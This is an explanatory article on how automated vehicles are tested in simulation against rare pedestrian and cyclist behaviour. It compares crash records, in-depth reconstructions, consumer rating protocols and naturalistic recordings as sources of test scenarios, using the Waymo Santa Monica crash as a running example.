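# Testing automated vehicles in simulation against rare pedestrian and cyclist behaviour: which scenario sources are trusted, and why

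## Why are pedestrian and cyclist tests built from scenarios rather than road miles?

An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without relying on a human to watch the road. Automatic emergency braking only brakes briefly when a crash is close and leaves the rest of the driving to a person. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, distinguishes between the two. The distinction matters because some of the most precise public pedestrian tests are for emergency braking, and passing them is much easier than driving a city street.

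Vulnerable road users are people outside a protective vehicle body, mainly pedestrians and cyclists but also riders of scooters and skateboards. An automated driving system (ADS) is designed to work within an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day its developer intends it for. A developer can make the problem easier by narrowing the ODD, for instance to exclude snow or fast roads, but a child can still run into the road in any ODD that includes ordinary streets.

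A conflict is a situation in which road users will collide unless at least one of them changes course or speed. The initiator is the person or vehicle whose surprising action starts the conflict, and the responder is whoever must react. The ADS is the responder when a cyclist swerves in front of it and the initiator when it turns across a cyclist's path. Exposure is how often a situation occurs per mile or hour of driving in a given place.

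On January 23, 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation file of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours and, by Waymo's report, had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Education Week, 2026), a drop that removes about seven eighths of the car's kinetic energy, which varies with the square of speed. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported that Waymo presented the braking as evidence that automation limits harm, while the Teamsters union called for the state to suspend the service. One crash cannot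 settle that dispute, which requires either a crash rate measured over a great many miles or a way to rerun the same event with one thing changed.

### What road miles can establish

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, is the classic treatment of the mileage question. Suppose an automated driving system has the same small probability F of a fatal event in every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then (1 − F)ⁿ. Solving (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 for F gives the largest value that still leaves a 5% chance of driving n miles without a fatal event.

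(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a tiny F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so F ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", if no events occur in n miles, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A developer who wants to show a rate below r therefore needs about 3/r miles without an event. Kalra and Paddock ran the calculation for all US road deaths, at 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million failure-free miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

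Pedestrian deaths are rarer per mile than road deaths as a whole, so testing for them requires more miles. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts 7,080 pedestrian and 1,103 cyclist deaths over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or 2.15 pedestrian deaths per billion miles. NHTSA's fact sheet *Pedestrians* (2026) counts 172 children aged 14 or under among those pedestrians. The rule of three then gives the following mileage requirements:

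| US deaths, 2024 | Number | Vehicle miles per death | Death-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars | Time for 3,067 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 7,080 | 465 million | 1.4 billion | 64 years | 2 years |
| Cyclists | 1,103 | 3.0 billion | 9.0 billion | 410 years | 13 years |
| Child pedestrians | 172 | 19 billion | 57 billion | 2,600 years | 86 years |

Both time columns assume the round-the-clock driving used in the RAND calculation, which no real fleet matches. The 3,067 figure is NHTSA's estimate of how many Waymo vehicles carried the system involved in the Santa Monica incident. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, project 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, or 2.03 per billion miles, which would raise the first requirement only slightly, to about 1.5 billion miles.

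The required mileage is lowest if no deaths occur during testing. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the pedestrian requirement to 2.2 billion miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, takes 96 deaths by Kalra and Paddock's method, or about 45 billion miles at the pedestrian rate. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 11 billion miles for showing that an ADS has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers by a set margin.

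Fleet growth has weakened the argument somewhat since 2016, and it is even weaker for injuries. NHTSA estimates that traffic crashes injured 71,635 pedestrians in 2024, one for every 46 million vehicle miles, so by the rule of three, 138 million injury-free miles would be enough. A large operator can drive that far in months, but only after it has decided to put the cars on the street without drivers.

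The human benchmark also has problems. A national rate per vehicle mile averages empty freeways with streets outside schools. According to the NHTSA fact sheet, 76% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened in the dark and 84% in urban areas, so a robotaxi confined to slow city streets by day needs a different comparison. It is unclear whether the national rate of 2.15 per billion miles is too strict or too lenient for it. Pedestrians' exposure is mostly unknown because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the United States has no good national data on miles walked. Counts of pedestrian deaths also depend on who is considered a pedestrian. The federal definition excludes people on skateboards, on scooters and in wheelchairs, while some states include some of them.

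The rule of three also assumes that F stays the same over all n miles, but every release is, strictly speaking, a new system with its own F. If a fleet drives 50 million miles between two releases with no pedestrian death, those miles alone give an upper bound of 60 deaths per billion miles, about 28 times the national figure. To add the older miles, the developer has to argue that the update made nothing worse, and an update that smooths braking behind other cars could easily delay braking for a cyclist. Older miles are still relevant because much of the code carries over, but how much they should count is a judgement that the formula doesn't determine. A simulated test has the practical advantage that engineers can rerun it on every release.

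### From a sentence to a runnable test

A scenario describes how a traffic situation unfolds over time, including the road, the people and vehicles on it, and what each does. Riedmaier and colleagues put the typical length at around 10 seconds. Testing with scenarios requires less driving than testing by road miles because it leaves out the long stretches in which nothing happens. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls a scenario with a pass or fail criterion, such as "no contact", a test case.

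In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail, which the field has largely adopted. They proposed three because experts who discuss hazards need plain language, engineers who write requirements need ranges of values, and a simulator needs exact numbers.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a child running out from behind a parked van into the path of an approaching car. Safety raters use similar descriptions. Vehicle Service Pros' *Latest safety tech on vehicles aims to protect pedestrians* reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, has a test in which a child runs out from behind two parked vehicles. *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026), from the European rating programme Euro NCAP,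 includes a similar test in which an adult cyclist rides out from behind an obstruction on the near side.

A logical scenario replaces the verbal description with parameters and a range for each. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to one value from its range, and a simulator can run a scenario only in this form.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20–50 km/h | 36 km/h (10 m/s) |
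| Running speed of the child | 5–12 km/h | 8 km/h (2.2 m/s) |
| Distance from the car's front to the child's line of travel when the child comes into view | 5–30 m | 12 m |
| Sideways clearance between the van and the car | 0.8–2.0 m | 1.5 m |

These ranges are illustrative. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) also sets a speed of 8 km/h for one variant of its crossing-pedestrian test. The dummy starts 4.0 m from the impact point and has the first 1.5 m to accelerate.

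Ten values for each of the four parameters make 10,000 concrete scenarios, and two more parameters make a million. Developers therefore sample, sometimes with importance sampling, which draws dangerous values more often than they occur in traffic and corrects for this afterwards. They also need to know which values occur together. A driver passing a van with 0.8 m to spare, for example, is probably not travelling at 50 km/h. The definition by Menzel and colleagues allows for probability distributions and correlations between parameters. However, *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users overlooked relations between the ranges in practice, and that the industry's standard file format for scenarios never included them. If developers sample each range independently, the test set will contain some situations that hardly ever arise.

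How hard is the concrete case? The usual measure is time to collision, the time left before two road users meet if both keep their present speed and course. For a car closing on something ahead, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. The US standard for emergency braking, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, uses the same relation to lay out its tests with a stopped or slower car ahead, which start at a time to collision of 5.0 seconds. A child crossing at right angles has no speed along the road, so the closing speed is simply that of the car:

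time to collision = 12 m ÷ 10 m/s = 1.2 s

Dividing distance by speed gives a meaningful time to collision only if the car and the child are on course to meet, as they are here. In 1.2 seconds the child covers 2.7 m and ends up 1.2 m into the path of the car, which is 1.8 m wide. Had the child appeared 16 m ahead, the same formula would give 1.6 seconds, but the child would have crossed its path before the car arrived.

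If the ADS takes 0.3 seconds to detect the child and apply full braking at 8 m/s², the car rolls 3 m, then needs another v²/2a = 6.25 m to brake, and stops 2.75 m short of the child's path. At 50 km/h, with the same delay and braking, the car hits the child at about 30 km/h. Much of the outcome therefore depends on the car's speed before the child becomes visible.

This matters for the Santa Monica case, where NHTSA is asking whether the car was appropriately cautious so near a school at drop-off time. A scenario that begins with the car already at 36 km/h and the child stepping out can measure reaction and braking but not caution. To measure caution, the scenario has to begin earlier, with the school and the double-parked cars in view and the ADS free to choose its own speed.

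### Three meanings of "corner case"

Engineers use "corner case" loosely for the rare situations that worry them, and the term covers at least three different problems.

Sometimes one factor takes a rare value, such as a child running at 15 km/h when the range in the table stops at 12. Widening the range fixes this.

More often, the rare event is a combination of common factors. Low sun, a gap between parked vans and a child chasing a ball are all ordinary. If each were present in 1% of street miles, independently of the others, all three would coincide in one mile in a million. But such factors are seldom independent. Outside the Santa Monica school, double parking and children on foot coincided because it was drop-off time, so multiplying their separate frequencies would badly understate how often they occur together. Zhang and colleagues trace how a combination leads to harm. A triggering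 condition such as glare makes the camera software briefly miss an object. The tracking software usually compensates, but harm becomes likely when the miss happens in a situation that leaves no time to recover.

People sometimes do things that nobody listed. The table above has no parameter for turning back, so no amount of sampling from it will produce a child who runs out, stops, and turns back for a dropped shoe. Coverage is the share of a stated space of situations that the tests have examined, so it can be complete even when the tests miss the event that matters. Narrowing the ODD does not fully solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues hold that an ADS should tolerate a certain amount of misbehaviour by others and that the ODD should include it, but they know of no method for defining an ODD completely. This leaves the line between a failure of the system and an event outside its remit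 rather vague.

### Four questions to ask of a scenario source

Developers take their scenarios from crash records, recordings of near misses and ordinary traffic, and computer searches for failures. Four questions help distinguish what each source is good for.

A simulated failure is of little interest if the event could not really happen. A crash report describes an event that did happen, but a search algorithm that moves a simulated pedestrian at will may find a collision that requires the pedestrian to accelerate faster than a person can.

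Is its frequency known? Without exposure, a list of failures says nothing about risk. Expected collisions per mile are a sum over scenarios:

collisions per mile = Σ (occurrences of the scenario per mile × probability of collision when it occurs)

Suppose an ADS always fails in one scenario. If that scenario arises once in 10 million miles, the failure alone causes 100 collisions per billion miles. If it arises once in 10 billion miles, the failure causes 0.1 collisions per billion miles. The simulation gives the same result in both cases. Riedmaier and colleagues call the step from judging single scenarios to judging overall safety one of the key challenges of scenario-based testing.

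A crash can be replayed in simulation only if the record describes the behaviour before impact in enough detail. In the worked example, the car stops in time if the child is 12 m away but hits the child at 9 m. NHTSA's public summary of the Santa Monica crash places the child behind a double-parked SUV but gives neither the child's running speed nor the distance at which the child came into view. An analyst with only that summary would have to assume both values, and could choose ones that make the car look good or bad.

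A recorded scenario depends on the car that was there, because the people in the recording were reacting to it. If new software brakes a second earlier in simulation, the recorded cyclist still swerves to avoid a car that is no longer in the way. Riedmaier and colleagues raise this problem for developers who run new software passively in customers' cars and then simulate what it would have done. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish a recorded trajectory, which comes from one particular run, from a specification that fixes the starting scene and leaves the rest to models of how each road user behaves. Such a specification can be used to test any automated driving system, provided that the models of people are good.

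Test results can also depend on how the scenarios were selected. If scenarios were chosen by searching for one release's weaknesses, a rival system may pass them easily without being any safer. Riedmaier and colleagues warn that when the tests are few, fixed and public, developers will fit their systems to those cases, and the score may no longer reflect how the car drives elsewhere.

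## What do crash records show, and what do they leave out?

A crash record proves that an event can happen. It may also show how often the event happens, or let an engineer replay it with a different driver, depending on who collected the record and how soon they reached the scene.

### From police forms to reconstructed crashes

Police reports cover the most crashes, and NHTSA builds two national databases from them. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) lists every crash on a US public road that kills someone within 30 days. The Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) is a sample of police-reported crashes of all severities, from which NHTSA estimates national totals. The European Union's database, CARE, pools member states' statistics. For a crash with a pedestrian or cyclist, such records usually give the place, time, light, weather, injuries and a code for the type of crash, but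 seldom speeds or paths. For this reason, *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) uses official data only to scale its results up to a region, and takes the crashes it simulates from more detailed files.

The codes can still be specific. *Harmonized Pre-Crash Scenarios for Reaching Global Vision Zero* (Lara, Skvarce and colleagues, 2019) reports that FARS has 56 codes for pedestrian crashes and 78 for cyclist crashes. The pedestrian code "dart-out" covers someone who walks or runs into the road from behind something that blocked the driver's view until an instant before impact. This is almost a functional scenario, but it has none of the numbers a simulator would need.

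For in-depth crash studies, investigators go to the scene soon after the crash, inspect the vehicles and interview the people involved. The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) covers about 2,000 injury crashes a year around Dresden and Hannover and records more than 2,000 details of each (Sui, 2020, *Car crashes with two-wheelers in China*). Its Chinese counterpart, CIDAS, adds 500 to 600 crashes a year from five cities. The US equivalent, the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), includes only crashes in which a passenger vehicle had to be towed. A car that has hit a pedestrian can often drive away, so CISS has little data on these crashes.

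For some GIDAS cases, analysts also reconstruct the motion before the crash. They use a digital sketch of the scene and reconstruction software to produce the Pre-Crash Matrix, which gives each road user's position, speed and acceleration every hundredth of a second for up to about five seconds before impact. A simulator can run this file directly, and an analyst can replace the human driver in it with an ADS or a braking system.

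The reconstructions also show what drivers did. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 471 reconstructed crashes in which a car and a pedestrian were both going straight and their paths crossed. When the pedestrian came from the right, cars were travelling at an average of 37 km/h two seconds before the collision and 33 km/h at impact. The hardest braking in each crash averaged only 1.4 m/s², compared with about 8 m/s² in an emergency stop. Many of these drivers must have braked very late or not at all.

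### From 4,272 cyclist crashes to a list of tests

*Car-to-Cyclist Crashes in Europe and Derivation of Use Cases* (Wisch, Lerner and colleagues, 2017) is one of the clearest accounts of how crash records are turned into tests. It came from PROSPECT, an EU-funded research project on protecting pedestrians and cyclists. The work began with crashes between one car and one cyclist in towns from 2000 to 2013, taken from GIDAS, the German in-depth crash database. CARE, the EU-wide crash database, held too little detail for the task, and an in-depth Hungarian sample had only 100 cases.

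| Step | Crashes remaining |
|---|---|
| Select urban crashes between one car and one cyclist | 4,272 |
| Keep crash types that make up at least 1% of the sample | 3,497 |
| Read each file and add right of way, road layout and the driver's task | 3,171 |
| Group the crashes into "use cases" | 2,669 |

A use case is a fairly detailed functional scenario that specifies who had priority, which way the cyclist was riding, what the driver intended to do and the shape of the road. The team identified 35 use cases by reading and sorting crash records. Sui instead used cluster analysis on Chinese data, in which an algorithm groups crashes that are similar on chosen features. Clustering reduces the influence of the analyst's expectations but does not remove it. Sui chose the five features, and settled on six clusters even though nine fitted the data better, because some of the nine were too small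 to be useful.

The PROSPECT team then weighted the crashes so that the mix of crash types and injuries matched German national statistics, and ranked the use cases by the cost of the injuries:

score = Σ (weighted casualties at each severity × cost of one casualty at that severity)

The scenario that ranked first was a car turning right out of a minor road and failing to give way to a cyclist crossing from the right, who was riding against the usual direction on a pavement or cycle lane. Wisch and colleagues suggest that drivers turning right look left for a gap in traffic and don't expect a bicycle from the other side. Something also blocked the view in 26% of these crashes, compared with 12% when the cyclist came from the left. The scenario that ranked second was a cyclist riding off the pavement on the right, directly in front of a car going straight. Something blocked the view in about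 half of such crashes away from junctions.

This detail is useful to an ADS developer because a test with the same two paths but no junction or priority rule would miss why drivers fail. An earlier project, CATS (Cyclist-AEB Testing System), had described its scenarios by the bicycle's direction and the car's manoeuvre, and Wisch and colleagues point out that it left out road layout and traffic rules. CATS nevertheless influenced consumer testing more directly. According to Sui, it took the most common scenarios among killed and severely injured cyclists, added speeds, collision points and sight obstructions from in-depth crash files, and proposed four tests. Those tests became the basis for the cyclist tests that Euro NCAP introduced in 2018.

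The current set, in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), is larger:

| What the cyclist does | Cyclist's speed | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the near side (the kerb side) | 15 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Crosses from the near side, from behind an obstruction | 10 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Crosses from the far side | 20 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Rides ahead of the car in the same direction | 15 or 20 km/h | 20–80 km/h |
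| Rides straight on while the car turns across the path | 15 km/h | 10–25 km/h |

The pedestrian tests follow the same pattern. Adults walk at 5 km/h or run at 8 km/h, and a child comes out from behind parked cars.

The tests do not include PROSPECT's top-ranked crash in its original form. In the turning tests, the cyclist rides parallel to the road that the car is leaving, while the German cyclists were crossing the mouth of that road. The nearest equivalent is probably the near-side crossing with the car at 10 km/h, but in that test the car goes straight on. A pass therefore shows that the car can detect and brake for a bicycle from that side, but not that it can do so while planning a turn.

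### What the sorting removes

The 1% threshold alone removed 775 crashes, or 18% of the sample, because they were unusual. This is sensible for a safety rating, since a laboratory has a limited number of days on the track, but it is a serious loss for anyone studying rare behaviour. By the end of the process, the 35 use cases covered 62% of the crashes, and the ten highest-ranked covered about 36%. A developer looking for unusual cyclist behaviour would do better to start with the discarded crash records than with the published ranking.

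Restricting the sample to towns also affected PROSPECT's list, in which crossing crashes dominated. Across Germany, Hungary and Sweden, the largest group of cyclist deaths in collisions with cars came from crashes in which the car and the cyclist were travelling along the same road, with shares from 25% to 64%. In Germany, these crashes were the most common fatal type on rural roads but not in towns. Testers may reasonably put crossings first for a robotaxi confined to a city, but they should not do so for a car meant for country roads.

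Weighting can change the results as much as selection. Petersson and colleagues compared German pedestrian crashes before and after weighting them to match all police-reported crashes in the country, and set them beside claims to If, an insurer, in Sweden:

| Type of car-to-pedestrian crash | GIDAS, unweighted | GIDAS, weighted | Swedish insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both going straight, paths crossing | 69% | 52% | 53% |
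| Car turning | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| Car reversing | 7% | 17% | 16% |

The weighted German figures are close to the Swedish ones, which is some evidence that the method works. A developer using the unweighted figures would have underestimated how common reversing is by more than half.

Weights also affect how good a system looks. *Holistic pedestrian safety assessment for average males and females* simulated 61,914 pedestrian scenarios, and emergency braking avoided the collision in 24,081, or 39%. With each scenario weighted by its estimated probability, braking reduced crash risk by 82%, because it handled the likely scenarios much better than the unlikely ones. The weighted figure is the relevant one for road safety, but it is only as accurate as the estimated probabilities. The unweighted count is still useful for showing how often the system fails when unusual scenarios count as much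 as common ones.

### Why Euro NCAP now varies its tests

Euro NCAP's basic tests use a dry track with nothing else near the car's path except obstructions the test requires. The dummy moves in a straight line at a set speed. Petersson and colleagues cite evaluations of cars in real traffic that found that driver assistance had only a limited effect on crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. They also cite track tests in which performance fell as the surroundings became more realistic. Evidence on the size of the real-world effect is mixed. Sui cites a Swedish estimate of a 70% reduction, but it was based on too few crashes to be statistically significant.

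Petersson and colleagues were part of VERDAS, a Swedish project that reviewed individual pedestrian crashes to find what uncluttered test tracks lacked. In around half of the crashes, something partly or wholly hid the pedestrian. Most often it was a vehicle moving or stopped in traffic, whereas the established tests use parked cars. Street furniture was almost always present. Cameras on Volvo cars captured 33 of the crashes, and the images from 30 of them showed several posts on the side the pedestrian came from. In 6 of the 33, other people were within seven metres of the person the car hit, so the software had to pick out one pedestrian among several.

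The project's findings fed into Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols, which add "robustness layers", or variations on the standard tests. A pedestrian dummy may move 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower than usual, and a cyclist dummy 5 km/h faster or 3 km/h slower. The dummy may also start 25% closer to the impact point, or cross at an angle of up to 20 degrees from the usual line. A human may steer the car instead of a robot. Euro NCAP picks one such variation at random for each scenario for the test laboratory to run. In the previous section's terms, a fixed concrete scenario has become a logical one with narrow ranges, so a manufacturer can no longer tune the system to a single known case.

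The change is modest so far. Robustness counts for at most 2 of the 20 points for pedestrian and cyclist tests. For weather, glare, clutter and unusual appearance, manufacturers mainly submit evidence from their own road data, although Euro NCAP can ask for a track test of some of these. The dummies' behaviour also remains simple, and none of the variations has a pedestrian hesitate or turn back. The fastest pedestrian dummy runs at 11 km/h (8 plus 3). Pedestrians who came from the right in the German reconstructions averaged 7 km/h with a standard deviation of 4.4, so one standard deviation above the mean is slightly faster than the dummy.

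### An official test set against real Chinese crashes

In *Evaluating automated emergency braking performance in simulated car-to-two-wheeler crashes in China* (2021), Sui, Lubbe and Bärgman tested how much difference the choice of scenarios makes by running the same simulated braking system on three sets of conflicts with two-wheelers. The first was the official set planned for 2021 by C-NCAP, the Chinese rating programme. The second was an alternative set that Sui and colleagues had derived from CIDAS by clustering. The third consisted of reconstructed crashes from SHUFO, an in-depth database in Shanghai.

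| Scenario set | Cases | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Official C-NCAP set | 14 | 100% |
| Alternative set from crash clusters | 151 | 37% |
| Reconstructed real crashes | 113 | 46% |

These results are for a sensor with a 70° field of view and brakes that come on at a time to collision of 1.1 seconds. Sui's thesis, written before the article came out, gives 46% for the alternative set and 36% for the real crashes, but the official set was far easier in both the thesis and the article.

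The official conflicts came in only three forms. A two-wheeler crossed at right angles from the left or the right, or the car caught up with one from behind. Everyone went straight, in daylight, with a clear view. With the thesis's braking strength of 8.82 m/s² and no delay, a car that starts braking 1.1 seconds before it would reach a fixed point can stop in time from any speed up to

2 × 8.82 m/s² × 1.1 s = 19.4 m/s, or about 70 km/h

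The system therefore succeeds in almost any ordinary conflict but fails when it detects the two-wheeler too late. The official set contained little that would cause late detection.

A two-wheeler's speed can keep it out of a car sensor's view. If a car and a two-wheeler approach the same point at right angles and at steady speeds, the two-wheeler stays at a constant angle from the car's nose. The tangent of that angle is the two-wheeler's speed divided by the car's. A 70° sensor covers 35° on each side, and the tangent of 35° is 0.7, so if the car is travelling at 40 km/h, any two-wheeler faster than 28 km/h stays out of view practically until impact. An electric scooter at 45 km/h, a speed Sui considers typical for China, would be at 48°. Turning can also cause a conflict with little warning, because a rider who swings left from the lane beside the car isn't on a collision course until the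 turn begins, and by then there may be less than 1.1 seconds left. The study recommends adding both kinds of conflict to the official tests.

The study is good evidence that a system can score perfectly on a small, tidy test set and still fail in most real crashes. It is weaker evidence about pedal cyclists, because Sui's two-wheelers include electric scooters and motorcycles, and only 69 of the 672 in the clustering study were bicycles. The real crashes came from one district of Shanghai and were mostly serious, since the database requires an airbag deployment or at least a medium-level injury such as a broken bone. The simulated sensor also detected every two-wheeler within its field of view in any light, so a real system of this design would probably have done worse. An ADS, however, can slow down well before the last 1.1 seconds.

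### Crashes that nobody records

Weighting in-depth cases to match police statistics cannot account for crashes the police never recorded. Police miss many injuries, and Sui notes that they miss slight ones more often than severe ones. The gap is particularly large for crashes involving only a cyclist. Wisch and colleagues report that these are the largest group of cyclist crashes in Sweden and that the police have no report of the great majority. Most have nothing to do with cars, but the group could easily include riders who swerved to avoid a car and fell without touching it, and ADS developers would want to know about those crashes.

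To estimate what is missing, researchers link police records to hospital records and look for people who appear in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police list 600 injured cyclists, hospitals list 800, and 400 people are on both lists. The police then found half of the hospital's patients. If they were equally likely to find everyone else, the true total is

600 × 800 ÷ 400 = 1,200

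The assumption of independence is doubtful because a badly hurt cyclist is more likely to see both a police officer and a doctor. This makes the overlap between police and medical records larger than chance would produce, so the estimate is too low.

Under-reporting matters most for scenario selection when it affects some crash types more than others. In Swedish police data, the most common serious cyclist crashes involved a car going straight and a cyclist crossing. In a database of insurance claims involving Volvo cars, crashes with a turning car were the most common, at 37%. Wisch and colleagues offer under-reporting as one explanation for the difference, along with coarser police categories, different injury thresholds and the insurance data's restriction to one make of car. It is hard to say which matters most, but a developer who relied on the police data alone might well give turning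 cars too little weight.

### Movement before impact

Even a reported crash may lack the facts that a simulation needs. In 30% of straight crossing crashes, the Swedish insurer's files did not show which side the pedestrian came from. FARS also often omits the direction of pedestrians and cyclists. When Lara and colleagues translated several countries' databases into one set of scenarios, they could automatically classify 70% of all the road users recorded in FARS and 75% of those in GIDAS. Where it was unclear who had caused a crash between a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist, they assumed that it was the vehicle. Some such rule is necessary, but any later count of how often pedestrians initiate conflicts will partly reflect that assumption.

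Analysts use physics and judgement to reconstruct what crash records leave out. They can narrow down the car's speed from skid marks, damage and resting positions, and many cars have an event data recorder that stores the speed for the last few seconds before the crash. Nothing similar records a pedestrian's speed, so analysts have to infer it from witness accounts and the person's age and injuries.

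A small error there can change the result. The child in the previous section ran 2.7 m between coming into view and the point of impact, in front of a car travelling at 36 km/h. If the child ran at 8 km/h, the car was 12 m away when the child came into view, and an ADS that needs 9.25 m to stop will stop before reaching the child's path. If the child ran at 11 km/h, the car was 8.8 m away, and the same ADS can't stop in that distance. Whether it hits the child then depends on where along the bumper the child would have been, which is also an estimate. A careful study would simulate the whole range of plausible speeds and report how often the collision occurs.

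### A record of human failures

Crash databases are also biased towards scenarios in which human drivers fail, and better investigation cannot remove this bias. The number of crashes in a scenario is the number of times it arises multiplied by the chance that the driver fails, and an automated driving system has a different chance of failing.

| | Child runs out from behind a van | Person walks a bicycle along the kerb |
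|---|---|---|
| Times the scenario arises | 1 million | 10 million |
| Chance that a human fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Crashes with human drivers | 100 | 1 |
| Chance that the ADS fails | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Crashes with the ADS | 10 | 100 |

The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Human drivers look the wrong way and brake too late. A camera system looks in every direction at once but might misread a person pushing a bicycle, which hardly any human would. Testers who relied on the crash records would spend nearly all their testing on the child and almost none on the scenario that causes most of the ADS's crashes. They would find a tenfold improvement where humans are weak, but would not learn where the ADS is worse.

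Reports of crashes involving automated vehicles show the failures of the automated driving system (ADS) rather than those of human drivers. NHTSA has required companies to file these reports since 2021. Most involve contact with other vehicles, and few involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Nationally, one pedestrian is injured per 46 million vehicle miles, so a fleet that drove no better than average in average surroundings would injure about two in 100 million miles. The number should be higher on city streets and lower with a good ADS, but either way there would be too few crashes to sort into types and rank as PROSPECT did.

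Each report can still be valuable, because the car's sensors will normally have tracked the pedestrian before impact, giving the operator measurements where a GIDAS analyst has estimates. The public version has much less detail, so only Waymo and the investigators could rerun the Santa Monica crash accurately. If the child in that crash had been half a second quicker and the car had braked just as late, there would probably have been no crash to report.

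## Can near misses and everyday traffic stand in for crashes?

Near misses of that kind are much more common than crashes, and cameras and radar can measure them as they happen. Developers therefore also use naturalistic data, which are recordings of ordinary road use with no experimenter directing behaviour. If a near miss is a crash that somebody averted at the last moment, these recordings could supply many of the scenarios missing from crash databases. But if near misses mostly have different causes from crashes, an ADS could pass thousands of tests built from them and still fail in the situations that injure people.

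### What the recordings contain

The best-known study with instrumented cars is SHRP 2, the second Strategic Highway Research Program, which fitted volunteers' cars in the United States with cameras, radar and accelerometers between 2010 and 2013. Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, report that it covered 3,247 drivers and almost 80 million km, with more than 1,000 crashes of varying severity. One camera filmed the driver, so researchers can check where the driver was looking.

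Dashcams are cheaper and far more numerous, but many save only a short clip when the car brakes hard. An instrumented bicycle can capture the no-contact falls that are largely missing from police data. Drones and roadside cameras record everyone who passes through one place. The drone dataset highD, for example, has 60 recordings of German motorways, averaging 17 minutes each, with the paths of 110,000 vehicles. It contains no pedestrians, but a similar dataset, inD, covers German intersections. ADS fleets also collect data as they drive. *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* used recordings from the fleets of the developers Motional and Lyft in the United States and Singapore.

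| Source | What it records of a pedestrian or cyclist | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented car | Position and speed while in view, along with the driver's glances | Movement before the person came into view |
| Dashcam | Video from the front of the car | Exact distances, and conflicts in which nobody braked |
| Instrumented bicycle | The rider's own speed, steering and braking | Children and others who don't volunteer |
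| Drone or roadside camera | The whole path through the site | Age, gaze, and everything outside the site |
| ADS fleet | Position and speed all around the car | Behaviour around cars with human drivers |

A drone can film a child behind a van before any driver could see the child, so its footage can provide the approach speed, which a crash analyst would have to guess. But a forward-facing car sensor with a narrow field of view may entirely miss people who cross from the side.

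### Turning recordings into tests

Scenario mining is the automatic extraction of scenarios from such recordings. de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe StreetWise, the system built by the Dutch research organisation TNO. It starts from a list of objects rather than raw video. For each object, the list gives a type, such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and its position, speed and heading over time. Applied to a pedestrian who crosses in front of a car, the process runs roughly as follows:

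1. Software divides each road user's motion into simple activities, such as keeping speed, slowing down or turning. It does the same for the surroundings, for instance when the car approaches something that blocks the view.
2. It attaches tags to these activities and searches for combinations that define a scenario category, such as a car going straight while a pedestrian crosses from the right.
3. It reduces each match to a few parameters, such as the speed of the car, the speed of the pedestrian and the distance between them.
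4. It estimates the category's exposure per hour of driving and fits a joint probability distribution to the parameters.
5. It draws new combinations of values from that distribution, and a simulator runs them as concrete scenarios.

The third and fourth steps supply the measured ranges, and the relations between them, that the hand-written logical scenario in the first section lacked. Multiplying exposure by the share of sampled scenarios that end in a collision gives the collision rate. To turn this into a risk of injury, de Gelder and colleagues weight each simulated collision by the probability that it injures someone.

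Suppose 500 hours of recordings contain 1,000 crossings, and a developer samples 10,000 tests from the fitted distribution. On average, about ten of the sampled pedestrians will be faster than any in the recordings. Their speeds depend on the curve the analyst chose to fit, and collisions are particularly likely in such extreme tests. If three of the 10,000 tests end in a collision, and there are two crossings an hour, the estimate is one collision per 1,667 hours. But all three collisions could easily come from the part of the distribution where there are no data.

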